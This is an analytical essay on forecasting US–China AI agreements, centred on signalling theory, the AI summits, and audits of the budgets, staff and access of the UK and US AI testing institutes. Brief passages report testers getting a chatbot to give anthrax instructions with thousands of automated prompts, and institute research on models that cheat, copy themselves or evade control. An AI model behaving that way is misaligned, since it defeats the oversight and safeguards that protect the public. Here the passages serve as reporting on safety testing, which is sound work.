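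In *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, Trager argues that a state that demands more may win a larger concession but is less likely to get a smaller one without a fight. Suppose a state can get a compromise worth 6 by asking for it. If it demands everything instead, it has a 60% chance of getting 10 and a 40% chance of war. A state that values war at 4 makes the large demand, which is worth 7.6 to it on average. A state that values war at −5 takes the compromise, because the large demand is worth only 4 to it. An observer can therefore tell the two states apart by their demands, even though the demands are cheap talk.

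If a government in AI talks insists on inspections when it could easily have had a hotline, it risks losing the hotline, which suggests that it cares a good deal about inspections. This inference holds only if the other side might accept. An insincere government could demand inspections it knows its rival will refuse, then blame the rival when the talks fail. A forecaster should ask whether the demand had a realistic chance of being accepted and whether the government gave up anything it wanted by making it.

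In *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager accepts that in highly adversarial settings, threats with no direct cost sometimes cannot change the other side's view at all.

### What moved the White House over Berlin

If audience costs matter, public statements should be more convincing than private ones, because a leader who breaks a private promise has no audience to face. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) tested this on the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union threatened to cut off Western access to West Berlin. They used more than 18,000 declassified documents to compare what Soviet and East German officials said and did with how the White House judged their willingness to use force.

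Katagiri and Min compared three kinds of signal. Newspaper reports described 91 hostile actions, 81 of which were delays or detentions of military convoys and transports. Private statements came from State Department cables, and public ones from translations by a US monitoring service. Katagiri and Min split the documents into passages of about 300 words, coded 1,909 passages by hand and trained a statistical model to classify the rest. They then checked, week by week, whether each kind of signal was associated with more White House documents expressing concern about Soviet resolve.

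Actions had the largest effect, followed by senior officials' private statements and then their public ones. According to the April 2018 draft, one extra hostile action eventually raised the number of worried White House documents by about 12 to 15% of its weekly average. A private threat raised it by 5 to 8%. A public threat raised it by 2 to 3%, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Even private threats had little effect, since it took between five and eight of them to produce one more worried document.

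Katagiri and Min's explanation is that public statements are noisier. Leaders address voters, allies and rivals at once, so their public messages vary more and officials find it harder to pick out the ones meant for them. Public actions can be noisy too. When the United States put its forces on high alert during the Yom Kippur War of 1973, many Soviet leaders thought President Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

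The study covers threats in a single crisis, and promises of restraint may work differently. Like Quek's experiments, it measures belief rather than accuracy. Because it relies on timing, some of the effects could reflect events that caused both the Soviet statements and the American concern. Still, the result is a problem for anyone forecasting AI agreements from the news, because outsiders mostly see public statements, which had the least effect on officials in the study. Private exchanges between Washington and Beijing may contain better evidence.

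### How to read a text

The list of signatories is the easiest place to start. A declaration's weight depends on whether the governments whose conduct would have to change have signed it. For a limit on advanced AI, the signatures of the United States and China count for far more than those of fifty countries without a frontier laboratory. A refusal deserves attention when the government took part in the meeting and could have signed, and especially when it explained why it didn't.

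The verbs are the next thing to check. If a government says it "will publish" a safety test by June, others can check whether it did. Saying that it "recognises the importance" of testing commits it to nothing, and "work toward" is not much better. One of the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 had them "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to score the companies on these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, and found some so vague that they questioned whether those commitments meant anything.

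A forecaster should then compare the text with the previous one and cross out whatever repeats it. Diplomats reuse language, so a paragraph that looks like progress may be three years old. Deletions also matter. If an earlier declaration mentioned catastrophic risks and the next one doesn't, somebody probably wanted the mention removed.

The most useful parts of whatever remains name a date, an organisation or a sum of money. These details don't make a promise binding, but they let outsiders check whether the government kept it, which they can hardly do with a promise to meet again "in due course".

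A forecaster can also judge a speech by whom it annoys. A minister who calls for AI safety at a safety conference pleases the audience. If a president who had campaigned against regulation told technology executives that he would accept a cap on training, he would risk losing donors and allies, so the forecaster should take the remark more seriously. Annoying foreigners is weaker evidence, since it can be popular at home.

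### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Neither the United States nor China signed every one of the main government texts from the four AI summits.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |

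The Bletchley Declaration contained a good deal that was new, and its 29 signatories, counting the European Union, included both the United States and China. They acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, which was evidence of concern in both Washington and Beijing. The declaration was much weaker evidence that they were willing to accept limits. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to work on "building respective risk-based policies across our countries". The word "respective" left each government free to set its own policy.

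In Seoul, companies made the more specific promises. Sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish safety frameworks by the summit in France, which gave outsiders a deadline to check. Governments also did some follow-up. Wang and colleagues describe how the United States convened the growing network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024 to work on three technical subjects, including how to test models. This added to governments' ability to verify an agreement but did not commit any of them to reaching one.

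China took part in the ministers' session in Seoul but did not sign their statement. This counts as a refusal by the same test that applies to the United States. The refusal is hard to interpret without a public explanation, because China may have objected to the statement's contents or to joining a text that the United States and its allies had shaped.

The Paris and New Delhi texts gave more space to access, development and sustainability, and less to severe risks. The United States and China were both among the more than 80 signatories in New Delhi. But the declaration's arrangements were voluntary, and the head of the American delegation told the same summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. A forecaster who counted only signatures would have concluded that American policy had reversed between Paris and New Delhi, but the speech suggests that it had hardly changed.

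None of the four texts required a government to stop doing anything. A government that opposed all limits could have signed all four, so the signatures should barely change a forecast of a substantive agreement.

### The refusal in Paris

About 60 countries and organisations signed the Paris statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined. When almost everybody signs a text, declining to sign can reveal more than signing. Suppose 98% of sincere governments and 90% of insincere ones would sign. A signature has a likelihood ratio of 98/90, or about 1.1, while a refusal has a ratio of 2/10, or 0.2. A forecaster who began with a 50% chance that a government was sincere would raise it to 52% if the government signed, but cut it to 17% if it refused.

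Those numbers are based on the assumption that governments refuse mainly because they oppose limits, but governments can have other reasons. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing but wants the employer to hire her as a well-paid manager before she reveals it. She would keep quiet whichever task it was, so the employer learns nothing about the task from her silence. A government might similarly refuse every text that touched on its AI policy, to keep its options open.

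The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A government that wanted stronger rules could have made the same complaint, and Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit and signed the earlier texts. But it may instead have wanted to stay close to Washington, and days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Because either motive could explain the British refusal, its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

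The American refusal was easier to interpret, because Vice President JD Vance gave a speech at the summit warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The speech annoyed some of his European hosts but pleased many of the administration's supporters, so he lost little by giving it. Even when a government loses nothing by admitting reluctance, the admission can be informative if that government would otherwise like to look cooperative. This administration may have wanted to look reluctant, which makes its admission less revealing than one from a government seeking approval at the summit.

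Even so, the refusal together with the speech was better evidence than a signature would have been. It suggested that the administration was less likely to accept limits negotiated by a large group of countries. It was weaker evidence about a bargain with China alone, and in 2026 the same administration agreed to hold AI talks with Beijing. For a substantive agreement, the American refusal in Paris should therefore get a ratio somewhat below 1 but well above the 0.2 in the example.

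### Do signatories keep unenforced pledges?

When a text contains a real promise, a forecaster still needs to know how often signatories keep promises that nobody can enforce. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has long tracked this for the G7 countries. It selects commitments from each summit and scores each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none. It converts the average to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%. The long-run average is about 75%.

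A country can score 75% by fully keeping half its promises and partly keeping the rest, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that members fully keep three promises out of four. The scores also can't show whether a government would have acted the same way without the promise. They cover only one of the two governments that matter most here, because China is not a member of the G7.

Wang and colleagues asked a similar question about the White House commitments. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed. Two researchers independently made each of the 480 judgments, using only information the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

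The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Since both groups had more than 15 months to act, Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, part of a high score reflects what a company would have done anyway.

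These scores count only compliance that companies proved publicly. A company that kept its word in private got no credit, even though only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they did. This matters most for the security of model weights, the files that would let a thief run a company's AI. The average score there is 17% if Palantir scored zero, as in the study's text, or 23% if it got full marks, as in the study's table. Both figures are low, but companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail.

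Some high scores are misleading. The commitment to label AI-generated sound and images got the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that made no such products received the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

A forecaster could start from a rough estimate of about 50% that a company will visibly carry out a particular unenforced pledge, but should adjust it for how much the pledge requires. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only two of the 16, OpenAI and Anthropic, got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. A promise to limit AI development would require more of its signatories than either of these, so 50% is probably too high for one that nobody can enforce.

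## Auditing money, staff and powers: the UK institute

An announced budget is another unenforced pledge until the government spends the money. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and often gets them before release, is a good case for practising how to check such a pledge. Three prime ministers have supported it since 2023, although they have said quite different things about regulating AI.

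### Ten questions and the documents that answer them

A forecaster can audit any such institute by asking ten questions in order. The table gives the British documents that settle each one.

| Question | What settles it | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How much did the government announce? | Press release | At once |
| 2. Over which years? | Budget or Spending Review tables, or a minister's written answer to Parliament | At once, or months later |
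| 3. Is the money new? | Earlier announcements and the department's budget estimates | Weeks to months later |
| 4. How much has the institute spent? | The department's annual accounts | Months after the financial year ends on 31 March |
| 5. How many technical staff does it have? | The institute's staff figures or a written answer | Irregularly |
| 6. Who leads it? | Appointment notice | At once |
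| 7. What can it compel companies to do? | Act of Parliament | Often years later |
| 8. Which models can it test before release? | Test results from the institute or the developer | Days to weeks after release |
| 9. What has it published? | Its reports and papers | Weeks to years after the work |
| 10. How much of its work has an international purpose? | A breakdown of budget or staff by project | Possibly never |

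The information available soonest is also the easiest for a government to make impressive. Any government can announce £100 million, but it has to hire capable people to publish good tests two years later.

The delay in the accounts is a problem for a forecast that ends on 1 January 2029. If funding announced in October 2026 starts in April 2027, the first full year of spending will end on 31 March 2028. The accounts for that year would probably appear that summer or later, a few months before the forecast ends. Until then, a forecaster has to use hiring and published work as rough substitutes.

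Reorganisations also make spending harder to audit, because a budget that moves between departments can look like a cut in one set of accounts and new money in the other. In September 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) was addressed to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, at the Cabinet Office and a new department covering business, innovation, science and trade. At the end of November the institute's website still listed it under the old science department.

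### From £100 million to £240 million

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. That November, around the Bletchley summit, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. It also lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, but that figure is the value of a national programme that other researchers also use. Counting it as the institute's own money would overstate the annual budget more than twentyfold.

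In June 2025 the Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years at a time, gave the institute £240 million. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, this came out of £2 billion for the government's wider AI plan. The article's phrase "the next three years" refers to a different sum, £1.2 billion for digital projects across government.

Whether the £240 million raises annual funding depends on how many years it covers. The review set day-to-day budgets for three years, from 2026–27 to 2028–29, and investment budgets for one more year. Over three years, £240 million would be £80 million a year, about 21% more than £66 million. Over four, it would be £60 million a year, about 9% less. A forecaster who doesn't know which period applies should leave the annual rate blank.

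The institute says it receives £66 million, but a new body that has trouble hiring may spend less than that.

Press totals can also cause double counting. In *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic version of their New York Times article, Satariano and Mozur put the institute's public funding at £360 million without giving the years. That total presumably overlaps with at least some of the sums above, so it can't simply be added to them.

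### The October 2026 Budget

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and his government announced another £120 million for the institute four days before its October Budget. HM Treasury's announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), gives no period for this money, though it does for some smaller items, such as £23 million over three years for an institute studying the economics of AI. If the £120 million also covered three years, it would add £40 million a year, or about 60% of the earlier £66 million. Over five years, it would add a little more than a third.

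The money seems to be new. HM Treasury calls it "additional", and *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, distinguishes the new money for AI security from existing quantum funding that the government had repackaged. TechUK had reason to welcome the announcement because it had asked for more funding for the institute, but it also knew enough to recognise repackaged money.

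TechUK counts a little over £415 million for AI security in the package:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab
- £120 million for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in national infrastructure
- £60 million for the first phase of a "Cyber Shield" to defend British networks.

The institute's share is 29%. Most of the rest would help Britain resist cyberattacks and disease outbreaks whatever other countries agreed about AI.

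On 1 December, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gave a larger total, crediting the Budget with "another £500 million" for cyber defences, frontier AI testing and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Some of the difference may come from items that techUK left out. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £154 million for cyber defences and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate AI agents that go out of control. But the £154 million may include the Cyber Shield or the infrastructure centre, so adding up the items could count some money twice.

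Downing Street also said the £500 million came on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review. But the institute alone received £240 million in that review, so the two figures must count different things. A forecaster should track the £120 million separately and ignore the totals.

A headline funding figure can combine government money with in-kind support from companies, as the Biosecurity Lab's does. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes the lab as having up to £300 million in backing, but only £100 million of that is government funding. The rest is up to £200 million in computing credits, model access and technical support from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models the AI Security Institute tests.

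### Staff and leadership

The institute reports more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff. Satariano and Mozur give about 100 employees in total. The two counts may come from different dates or use different definitions. To tell whether the institute is growing, a forecaster needs two counts made the same way a year apart.

Staff experience matters as much as headcount, because few people can do this work. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Satariano and Mozur watched four of its experts trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. When the chatbot refused direct requests, the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. A government can't acquire that skill quickly, so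 retaining such people is better evidence of capacity than announcing a budget.

In June 2026 the institute still had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. By early September Henry de Zoete was director, and in November he shared the title with Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, who had been chief technology officer, became vice-chair and an adviser to the government's AI Taskforce on 23 September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These appointments suggest the government wanted the institute to work, though a government interested only in cyber defence would have filled the same posts.

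The institute also has the attention of senior ministers. Burnham gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table and later quoted the institute's advice to a committee of MPs. But in September 2026 MPs on the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that their July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

### Powers, and the bill that has not come

The institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. When asked in Parliament in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Under that approach, a medical regulator, for instance, would deal with AI in medicine, and nobody would have special authority over the companies that train the most powerful models.

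Labour had promised more than this before it took office. Its 2024 manifesto, quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Weeks after the election, the King's Speech, in which a government sets out its planned laws, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* found neither a bill nor a consultation 20 months later. In September 2026, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no progress under Burnham either.

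Ministers still say they might legislate. In August 2026 Narayan said that binding rules were possible if voluntary arrangements stopped working, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. By October this had become "We will legislate wherever necessary", quoted in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed out that his plans contained no new power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. The minister decides what is necessary, so nobody could show that he had broken the promise.

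Downing Street's list of measures on 1 December still included no bill on frontier AI. It did include the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and extends the rules to data centres. In October Narayan had said that amendments to this bill would help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, the danger that AI systems act in ways their operators cannot stop. The amendment that Downing Street announced in December instead concerned a review of whether the bill should also cover government services. Better incident reporting would be useful, but it would not stop anyone from training a model.

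In September, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would set a hard limit by banning "artificial superintelligence", which it defines as AI able to seriously damage British security by overcoming the relevant human authorities. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) adds that the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which would also monitor and restrict the inputs needed to build such systems. The bill was due for a debate on 13 November, but it lacked government backing, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law. It is therefore stronger evidence of concern in Parliament than of the government's willingness to impose such a limit.

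A law on frontier AI would be a *tied-hands* signal. A minister who wanted to drop the duties it imposed on developers would have to ask Parliament to repeal them, in public and probably against opposition. The manifesto promise was supposed to tie the government's hands too, but breaking it has done the government little harm. Labour supporters, peers and campaigners have complained, and the government has still gone more than two years without a bill.

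This absence should count only moderately against British willingness to accept limits. Suppose 40% of governments that would accept limits would have passed such a law by now, compared with 15% of the others. The absence of a law then has a likelihood ratio of 60/85, or about 0.7, which lowers the probability that the government is willing from 50% to 41%. A willing government might hold back because it feared that companies would move abroad or stop sharing their models voluntarily, or because it wanted every country to accept the same rules together.

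### Access on loan

The institute has no legal powers, so it depends on companies' permission, which it learned in 2026 can change quickly. In April it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, according to Satariano and Mozur. It published results six days after the company announced the model. In August Narayan said that Britain was the only other country with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

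On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier. By 25 September, Kelly (2026) was reporting in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute might lose access to both companies' next models.

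Testing resumed in October with models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It had been interrupted because the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from such models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

The institute had the same budget and much the same staff throughout, but a forecaster would have judged its access nearly complete in August and doubtful in September. The audit should therefore assess access separately. Access also matters for any treaty, because an inspector that Washington can shut out would struggle to check whether American companies are complying.

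### What people read into the new name

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, days after Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would start a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with a new team and an explicit exclusion.

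Some critics concluded that the government had dropped questions of fairness. Others feared that "security" covered hackers and terrorists but not humans losing control of AI. The timing also made people suspect that Britain wanted to please the Trump administration. Defenders replied that the institute had always concentrated on the most serious risks and now had a name that described its job.

The government itself confirmed that the critics were right about bias. The institute's later list of research areas includes societal resilience and AI's influence on people's views, but not bias.

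Their fear about loss of control has held up less well. On the day of the renaming, Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. His letter to Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, cites a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

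Those were only statements, but the institute's later work is consistent with them. By June 2026 its research areas included how to oversee "somewhat misaligned" systems, meaning ones that do not quite pursue the goals their makers intended, and whether AI systems can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. It has since published research on what it calls cheating, when a model goes beyond its assigned task or breaks rules it was told to follow. The research suggests that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

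On 30 November the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's conclusion that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the directors stressed that they were highly uncertain. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, summarising a report by Politico, adds that the directors saw no reliable evidence that existing methods could control much more powerful systems. The letter is strong evidence that the institute had not given up the subject.

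The critics could still be right in a weaker sense, because loss of control may have received a smaller share of staff and money after the renaming than it would have otherwise. Published papers can't settle that. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented the institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, with headline findings about cyberattacks, software, biology and chemistry. It also reported that the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours. Only a breakdown of staff by project would show how much effort went into each subject.

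The timing is consistent with the new name being meant for Washington, but this is harder to check because ministers rarely write down such a motive. If they hoped to secure American cooperation, the interruption in September 2026 showed that the new name did not guarantee it.

The institute's new name was almost worthless as evidence about a treaty, because a name is easy to change and a government could have chosen "security" whether or not it wanted limits on AI. Forecasters who waited for the institute's research learned more than those who reacted to the new name in February 2025.

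### What testing capacity signals

Supporters of an international agreement can make a good case that Britain is building a testing capacity the agreement would need. If countries agreed not to release models that could help to make biological weapons, someone would have to test models for that ability. The AI Security Institute already does this kind of work. It can also test Chinese models without asking Beijing when their developers publish the weights. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Negotiators would want to know this, since a country that is catching up may see less reason to accept a limit.

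There is some demand for such a service. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes Britain as trying to be an "honest broker" between larger AI powers. The institute already has partnerships with similar bodies abroad, including one with Australia that provides for joint research and staff exchanges (IT Pro, *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*). On 30 November 2026 Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and Downing Street said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham wants the G20, which includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027.

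Still, testing finished models is only part of verification. To check a cap on training, inspectors would need to know which data centres exist, what chips they contain and what those chips have been used for. In October Narayan said that Britain could draw on the institute's expertise and the country's history of chip design to develop "AI verification". That was an ambition, and none of the AI security items in HM Treasury's release funds equipment or inspectors to check an international agreement.

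The other view is that Britain is buying national security, and the government's explanations mostly support it. In LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*, Narayan says the government wants to shape AI "in the interest of Britain and the British public". HM Treasury presents the package as a defence against hostile threats that will also encourage businesses to adopt AI. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October, days before the Budget, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Almost any government would have wanted more people who understood such attacks, even if it had no interest in a treaty.

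In April 2026 Starmer's technology secretary called a pause in AI development "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests. In the same speech, according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, she cited the AI Security Institute as an example of a government ready to move quickly. Burnham, who wants international guardrails, has put more money into the same institute. Support for the institute is therefore weak evidence of whether a government favours limits on AI.

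Both views can be true, because Britain can buy the capacity for its own protection and later use it to verify an agreement. But a government unwilling to accept limits also had good reason to spend this money. Suppose that, after a year of incidents like these, 95% of willing governments would have expanded the institute, as would 80% of unwilling ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, which would raise the probability that Britain is willing from 50% to 54%.

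The effect on a US–China agreement is even smaller, because Britain would not have to sign it. If such an agreement had a 10% chance with a willing Britain and an 8% chance without one, the forecast would rise from 9.0% to 9.1%.

A forecaster would learn more from spending that has fewer domestic uses. Britain could fund ways to inspect a data centre without exposing its secrets, invite Chinese scientists to repeat the institute's tests, or let foreign inspectors into Google DeepMind's London laboratories. The institute's close ties to British intelligence and defence may make Beijing wary of such offers, and Britain might have to give the work to a separate body if it wanted China to trust its inspectors.

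## Applying the same audit to the US institute

The American counterpart of the AI Security Institute is a small centre in the Commerce Department. A forecaster can ask the same ten questions about it, but the answers depend on three separate senders: the president, the department and Congress. It has also had three names:

- the AI Safety Institute, from November 2023 to June 2025
- the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), from June 2025 to autumn 2026
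- the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), since autumn 2026.

Under all three names it has belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards agency.

### An order that lasted fifteen months

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order, an instruction to the government that needs no vote in Congress. It required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute the same week to help carry out the order.

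President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He later called it an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in his own order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025).

A commitment ties a leader's hands only if breaking it is costly. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, and the Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal this one. Revoking it therefore pleased Trump's supporters, so the audience cost was probably negative.

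In 2023, an observer in Beijing could have allowed for the risk that a new president would revoke Biden's order. If there was an even chance of a new president in 2025, and an 80% chance that a new president would revoke the order, it had a 40% chance of being revoked, however sincere Biden was. A US–China limit that depended only on a president's signature would carry a similar risk in January 2029.

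The duty to share test results ended with the order, but the institute kept its staff and its voluntary arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced "Safety" in its name with "Standards and Innovation". The institute continued to test advanced models, and it continued to publish results for another year.

### Ten million dollars

Congress allowed the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* lists this as part of $55 million for AI research at NIST. The $10 million is a ceiling, so the centre could receive less. Congress had set the same ceiling for 2024, when the institute was starting.

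Two comparisons of the American centre's budget with that of its UK counterpart differ because only one counts a loan to the American centre. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million and says the UK institute has almost six times as much. The extra $5 million is half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80–90 million.

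The $10 million is a signal from Congress, not evidence of Trump's intentions. The White House had asked for large cuts at NIST, and Congress refused. The spending bill passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Passes FY 2026 Commerce, Justice & Science Appropriations Bill*.

Larger sums are better evidence of the administration's priorities. A White House fact sheet, relayed by the Azerbaijani news site 1news.az, credits the administration with more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. That is about 500 times the centre's annual allocation. A government could fund both and still accept limits, but the difference suggests testing is a low priority.

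Congress also told NIST to use the money to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities. This work could eventually help inspectors verify an agreement. For now, it helps the US government judge how far ahead it is, which a government opposed to any limit would also want to know.

The centre has no legal powers, and neither companies nor other departments have to act on its findings. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff. The centre does have some well-regarded specialists, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

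### Two departures and a silence

In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the administration. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising where he had worked.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The post still had no permanent holder in early November.

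Fall's exit is weaker evidence than it looks. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports a Commerce official's explanation that the appointment was interim from the start and that Raman was already assessing candidates. Burns's removal is more informative, but mainly about control, because it shows that the White House would override the Commerce Department on a hire within days. Even a president who wanted limits on AI might have distrusted a former employee of a company he was quarrelling with.

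In June, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. The White House had also made the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The centre continued to test models for the government's own use.

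The halt had a plausible security reason, since a detailed report on how well a model attacks computer networks could help an attacker choose which model to use. It was also supposed to last only while officials carried out an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June.

That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a separate, classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. The Commerce Department is consulted through NIST, but the order does not name the centre. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it authorises no compulsory licensing.

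Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design this voluntary framework. They met the deadline, according to an Axios report cited in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, but did not publish it. The centre was still not publishing in November, which makes the original explanation less convincing.

In autumn the White House cyber office refused to hand over key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Such secrecy weakens the framework as a commitment, because outsiders can't tell whether officials are following it.

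### Closer to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. According to a Reuters summary carried by CNA, they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A month later the Associated Press cited two former officials who said, less specifically, that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither report shows that the three officials had moved.

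Anonymous officials at the White House and the Commerce Department explained the plan differently. The White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. The senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. Each official gave an account that made their own side look good.

Critics fear that the centre will lose its independence. White House staff could tone down findings that embarrass a friendly company or delay a popular product. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objects more broadly that the administration treats model safety as a matter of national security, which favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The critics' fear has some basis, since Cairncross, one of the centre's supervisors, was among those who stopped it publishing.

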